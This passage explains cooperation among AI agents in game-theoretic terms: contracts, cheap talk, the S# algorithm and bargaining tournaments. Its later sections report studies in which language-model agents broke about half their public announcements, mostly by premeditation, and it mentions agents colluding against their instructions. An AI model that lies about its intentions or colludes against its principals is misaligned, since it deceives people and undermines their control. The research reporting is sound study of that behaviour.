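| **Reputation** | Cooperate with partners that have a clean record | 2 | 0 |
| **Mediator** | Delegate | 2 | 1 |
| **Contract, once signed** | Cooperate | 2 | 2 |

Reputation gives a weaker worst-case guarantee than repetition. A tit-for-tat player can lose a point to a constant defector only once, but an agent that trusts clean records can be cheated in every round by a new partner who has never defected before. A clean record doesn't prevent a partner from defecting next, which is why the worst-case rule eliminated strategic cooperation in Li and Lukyanov's model.

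Reputation can help a mildly cautious agent. At δ = 0.8, tit-for-tat is worthwhile if the partner is more than 25% likely to play it too, and a good record can raise even a pessimistic agent's estimate above that threshold. Reputation doesn't help a strict maximin player, because it considers only the worst case and not how likely that case is.

A mediator with the right rule removes the risk of cooperating, even though the other player can still refuse. Delegating and defecting both guarantee a payoff of at least 1, so a strict maximin player is indifferent between them. If it breaks the tie by comparing the other outcomes, it delegates. Two such players then get 2 each in a single round, which they could never reach through repetition because neither would cooperate first.

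The mediator's rule must be well designed, though. If only one player delegates and the mediator cooperates on that player's behalf, the player risks a payoff of 0. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the models' proposals made it an equilibrium for both players to delegate. The rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games. The guarantee also depends on the mediator following its published rule.

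Of the four mechanisms, only the contract raises an agent's worst-case payoff. In the example, a cooperator gets 2 even if the other player defects, because the defector has to compensate it. Cooperating therefore becomes the maximin choice, whatever the agent believes about its partner. Any payment above 1 makes cooperation the better move against either action, but a payment of 1.5 guarantees only 1.5. Until the other player signs, the guarantee is still 1, because that player may refuse. If it does, the agent loses nothing by having signed, because the contract has no effect and the agent can still defect.

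A contract can move points from one agent to another as well as support cooperation, so a cautious agent should still check the terms before signing. With contracts in the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 it could have had by rejecting every contract and contributing nothing, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that full cooperation yields. Claude's result varied enormously between repeats, and Tewolde and colleagues attribute its low average to Claude being "overly nice" to occasional defectors.

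In the experiments, a program added and subtracted the payments automatically. The manufacturer would need someone to check whether the supplier shipped the promised grade, and to collect the money if it did not. If nobody can do that, the contract can't be enforced, and a cooperator's worst-case payoff is 0 again.

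## What changes when agents can talk

Two agents without an enforceable contract can still exchange promises. Economists call such messages cheap talk because sending them doesn't directly change either agent's payoff and nothing binds the sender to them.

Cheap talk should change nothing in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the supplier's agent writes, before a single order, that it will ship the promised grade. The message is no evidence that it will, because the buyer's cooperation is worth 2 points to the supplier's agent whether it ships that grade or cheats. Even if the buyer's agent believed the message, it would still do better to defect. Cheap talk should also change nothing in a contract with a known last order, where backward induction still applies.

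### When a promise is worth believing

In the stag hunt, by contrast, the message "I will hunt stag" is believable. With payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, a hunter that plans to hunt hare gets 3 whatever the other does, so it has no reason to lie about its plan, while a hunter that plans to hunt stag wants the other to know. The message can therefore raise the other hunter's estimate of the probability that the sender will hunt stag above the 3/4 it needs to join in.

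Talk doesn't always work even in a stag hunt. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, point out that cheap talk also allows "babbling" equilibria, in which messages carry no information. Some stag hunts also reward lying. In the version they use, an agent that hunts hare gets 3 if the other hunts stag but only 1 if the other also hunts hare, so an agent planning to hunt hare has a reason to say it will hunt stag.

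The repeated prisoner's dilemma resembles this second version. When agents choose between grim trigger and always defect at δ = 0.9, a permanent defector gets 1.2 from a partner that believes its promise and 1 from a partner that doesn't, so it gains a little by lying. But an agent that expects to be believed does better by keeping its promise, which gets it 2.

A promise to cooperate is stronger evidence when fewer defectors make it. Suppose δ is 0.6 and the buyer's agent thinks its partner is equally likely to play tit-for-tat or always defect. The agent cooperates only if it thinks the probability of tit-for-tat is above 2/3. If every tit-for-tat player promises to cooperate and a share f of defectors does too, a partner who makes the promise is playing tit-for-tat with probability 1/(1 + f). The promise therefore persuades the agent to cooperate if fewer than half of defectors make it.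 At δ = 0.9, the threshold is only 1/9, so the agent would cooperate without any message.

Agents can also use messages to settle details that are slow to work out by trial and error, such as who goes first when two agents take turns. The infra-Bayesian hagglers may need thousands of rounds of passwords before they happen to start cooperating at the same moment. If they could talk, they could agree on a round in which to start.

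A strict maximin player ignores its partner's promises, even if the partner has kept a thousand of them, because the partner is still free to defect and so the worst case stays the same. The player's own promises don't help either, because a partner that knows how the player chooses also knows that it will defect. A signed contract can get the player to cooperate because it changes the payoffs.

Talk can still influence a less cautious agent. An agent that judges each option by the lowest probability it considers reasonable can raise that probability as its partner keeps its word. An infra-Bayesian agent could give some weight to the hypothesis that its partner does whatever it announces, without assuming what the partner will announce.

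### S#, an early agent that talked

Before language models, an agent needed a purpose-built mechanism to hold a conversation. For example, *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) introduced S# (pronounced "S sharp"), an algorithm that chose its messages from a fixed list of phrases.

S# first uses the payoffs to compute 13 strategies, including five trigger strategies, a simple reinforcement learner and the maximin strategy. It then repeats these steps:

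1. It estimates the most that each strategy could earn and drops those that fall short of its aspiration level, the payoff per round it considers achievable.
2. Of the rest, it keeps the strategies that fit the plan its partner last proposed. If none fits, it ignores the proposal.
3. It picks one of the remaining strategies, follows it for m rounds and sends phrases that match it, such as proposals, threats and explanations.
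4. It moves its aspiration level towards R, its average payoff over those rounds. The new level is λᵐ × the old level + (1 − λᵐ) × R, where λ is a number between 0 and 1.

The aspiration level works much like a haggler's demand, in that S# rejects any plan with a lower expected payoff. A partner's messages narrow the search for a plan, but they can't get S# to accept one that falls below that level.

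Without messages, S# is identical to an older algorithm, S++. Crandall and colleagues compared S++ with 24 other algorithms across the whole range of two-player, two-action games, and S++ ranked at or near the top on every measure. M-Qubed, one of the other algorithms, had an average rank of about 13th.

In the final study, 66 people played three repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. Messages doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, whether people played with each other or with S#. Two copies of S# cooperated without messages about as often as people did with messages, and messages made the copies cooperate even more consistently.

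People did worse partly because many of them broke promises or abandoned cooperation that was already working. S# usually did what it said, because its phrases came from the strategy it was following. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had kept their word and stuck with cooperation. But this honesty was a design choice, and a developer could attach the same friendly phrases to a strategy that defects.

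### The same game with and without messages

Several recent experiments let language models write their own messages and measure the effect by switching communication on and off. Lorè and colleagues paired copies of four small open models for ten rounds, with or without a one-sentence message from each player before each move. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, let four larger models exchange a single word before a stag hunt. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) compares public and private messages in groups of agents that decide how much to contribute. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a chatbot, and the reported cooperation rates are the people's.

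| Experiment | Game | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorè and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 82% |
| Lorè and colleagues | Stag hunt | 71% | 89% |
| Madmoun and Lahlou | Stag hunt, four different models | 0% | 97% |
| Madmoun and Lahlou | Stag hunt, two pairs of related models | 52% | 100% |
| *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* | Group contributions, public messages | 59% | 92% |
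| *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* | Group contributions, private messages only | 59% | 70% |
| *Playing Against the Machine* | Prisoner's dilemma, people with a chatbot | 49% | 84% |

Theory explains the jump from 0% to 97% better than the other results. If catching a stag takes all four hunters and yields 4 each, while a failed stag hunt yields 0 and hunting hare yields 3, then hunting stag is worthwhile only for a hunter who thinks each of the other three is at least about 91% likely to join. Four unrelated models have little reason to be that confident until they hear from each other.

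The figures for the small models are harder to interpret. Without messages, most copies of Qwen and Granite alternated between the two moves, whatever the game. Messages stopped this, and Qwen's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 44% to 91%. The other two models, Falcon and Gemma, were steadier without messages, and their cooperation rose by only about 10 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and almost nothing in the stag hunt.

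Some of the benefit may come from having any text at all before the move. Lorè and colleagues replayed the models' decisions with the partner's message replaced by irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the sky. For Qwen, the irrelevant text reduced the expected rate of switching between moves by 7 points, compared with 13 for the real message. For Falcon, it reduced switching about as much as the real message did. The test did not measure whether irrelevant text also made the models more cooperative.

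Cooperation also depends on who can hear the messages. In the group experiment, Gemini cooperated 55.5% of the time in silence, 31.5% with private messages only, and 99.5% with full communication. According to the paper, private messages lead to side deals and unenforceable promises, while public ones establish norms that the agents then follow. When people played with the chatbot, a single exchange before the game was enough to raise cooperation, and chatting before every round added less than a percentage point.

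Talk also helps agents share scarce resources. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), two agents drew on a common supply, and conversation raised their joint efficiency from 18% to 63% when their needs conflicted most.

More cooperation doesn't always mean higher payoffs, however. Madmoun and Lahlou also ran a public goods game in which four players could pay to punish one another. When the pot grew by a factor of 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut the average payoff from 184 to 128. Larger contributions increase the group's total, so the loss must come from punishment, which lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and the target. When the pot grew by a factor of 4, contributions reached 100% and payoffs rose slightly. But at that factor, with four players and an equal split, each player gets back everything it contributes, so it loses nothing by contributing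 as promised.

More cooperation between agents is not always good for the people they serve. Agents that set prices could use messages to collude, and agents have also cooperated with each other against their instructions.

### When agents lie

These experiments mostly count cooperative moves. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, instead compared what agents said with what they did. Groups of five agents, running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick, played ten rounds of six games:

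- **Diner's dilemma.** Five diners split the bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. Each gets 3 if all order cheap and 2 if all order expensive, but switching to the expensive dish always gains a diner 3.8.
- **Public goods.** Each player can put up to five tokens into a pot that grows by half and is then split equally.
- **Tragedy of the commons.** Each player takes up to five fish, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 15.
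- **Volunteer's dilemma.** A player that doesn't volunteer gets 1 if someone else does and loses 5 if nobody does. Volunteers get 0.
- **El Farol bar.** Going to the bar pays 10 if fewer than half of the players go and costs 5 otherwise. Staying at home pays 0.
- **Weakest link.** Effort is costly, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group.

In each round, an agent first wrote a private plan for what it would do and what it would say. The agents then made public announcements in turn, and each chose its move after seeing all of them. After every round, the agents rated how much they trusted one another and used these ratings in planning the next round.

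An agent breaks its word if its move differs from the one it announced. Shi and colleagues call the break premeditated if the agent's private plan had already named the move it made. The table gives the share of announcements that agents broke when all five ran on the same model, with the share of those breaks that were premeditated in parentheses.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
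|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's dilemma** | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| **Public goods** | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| **Tragedy of the commons** | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| **Volunteer's dilemma** | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| **El Farol bar** | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| **Weakest link** | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

Averaged over all 18 combinations, agents broke 49% of their announcements, and about four-fifths of the breaks were premeditated. The pattern across games broadly fits the theory. Agents were most honest in the weakest-link game, which resembles a stag hunt, and least honest in the diner's dilemma, which is a five-player prisoner's dilemma.

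Agents often broke their word without having planned to in the volunteer's dilemma, the El Farol bar problem and the tragedy of the commons. In these games, other players' announcements can give an agent a good reason to change its mind, so some of these breaks are probably adjustments rather than lies. For example, an agent that said it would go to the bar should stay at home if everyone else then says they are going.

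The set-up may also have encouraged lying. The prompts told agents to maximise their own outcome, said that the plan and the final move would stay private, and asked for the intended move and the announcement separately. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in single-round games where the researchers assigned the announcements. The models broke them in about 57% of scenarios, and most did so without ever mentioning that they were breaking a promise.

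Agents can break their promises without hurting anyone. In the diner's dilemma, GPT and Llama agents broke their word about equally often. GPT agents usually announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and earned 2 each. Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one. They cooperated almost perfectly and earned 2.99 each.

Agents also do not always cooperate more as they become more honest. In the public goods game, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round and 8% in the last. Their average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so they were contributing about two of their five tokens by the end. GPT agents became just as honest, but their payoff ended at 5.03 because they had learned to announce truthfully that they would contribute almost nothing.

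### Who gains when models mix

Payoffs differed most when Shi and colleagues mixed models in the diner's dilemma. A single Llama agent that announced first earned 0.82 per round among four GPT agents, which earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62 each. It earned less in both groups when it announced last. A single Claude agent among four Llama agents earned 5.99, close to the maximum of 6.8. Claude and GPT agents gained nothing from each other because both always ordered the expensive dish.

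Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to Llama treating an announcement as a commitment and responding with cooperation, while GPT and Claude treat it as cheap talk. Their own figures don't fit this well, because Llama cooperated more with the agents that usually announced they would defect. The payoffs imply that the lone Llama agent ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds among GPT agents and 52% among Claude agents, while the others practically never did. The GPT agents broke 79% of their announcements in that pairing, so they usually promised to order the cheap dish. The Claude agents broke only 14%, so they usually said they would order the expensive one.

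Llama kept cooperating with partners that never reciprocated, and the gap lasted all ten rounds. A tit-for-tat player would have stopped cooperating after the first. The result doesn't always hold. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 each and the GPT agents only 1.53. A developer would therefore have to test its agent with the partners it is likely to meet.

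The El Farol bar game also produced unequal payoffs. Shi and colleagues put the gaps in this game below 0.40, but their results include a gap of 8.5 between a lone Claude agent and four Llama agents. The Llama agents nearly always stayed at home, so the Claude agent had the bar to itself. This didn't lower the Llama agents' payoffs, because they also stayed at home and earned about 0 when they played only each other.

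The study has no condition without announcements, so it can't show whether talk made these groups more or less cooperative.

### Bargaining is a different game

The two agents have to agree on a price before the supplier's agent can cheat on an order. This bargaining depends on talk, but unlike in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, neither side can exploit the other's cooperation without its consent, because there is no deal until both accept. The main threat each side can make is to walk away immediately rather than to retaliate the next month.

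A ruthless bargainer faces a trade-off that a defector does not, because demanding a larger share makes a deal less likely. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 for a chair and the seller would accept 60, so a deal creates a gain of 40. An agent that insists on 36 of the 40 and gets a deal one time in three averages 12. An agent that asks for half and nearly always gets a deal averages almost 20.

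A cautious agent has less trouble here than in the prisoner's dilemma. If a binding offer is better than no deal, even a maximin player can safely accept it. But the player can't use the maximin rule to decide how much to ask for, because the worst response to any demand is a refusal.

The largest test of bargaining styles is a competition that Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues at MIT describe in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which *PNAS* published in 2026. People from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents, which then took part in over 180,000 negotiations. The agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

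Warm agents did better on all the main measures, including how often they reached a deal and how much value they gained from it. Expressing gratitude and asking the other side questions were associated with better results, while long conversations more often ended without a deal. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value when they reached a deal.

MIT described two of the entries (GlobeNewswire, 2026). "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to claim much value. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to get as much as it could from the deal. It did well both at reaching deals and at claiming value.

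Vaccaro compares these results with Robert Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments around 1980, in which "nice" strategies did well. But Axelrod called a strategy nice if it never defected first, which is different from having a warm manner. Therapist 2.0 shows that a warm agent can still bargain hard. Warm prompts may also have come from people who wrote better prompts in general, so the link between warmth and success doesn't prove that warmth caused the success. Curhan adds that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it can't walk away.

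Aggression can be profitable in other settings. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in a multiplayer trading game. The statistical agents made aggressive offers that others frequently rejected, yet they earned the most, while the language models traded conservatively. One possible reason is that an agent loses little from a rejected offer when it can make another, whereas it loses the whole deal if its partner walks away from a two-sided negotiation.
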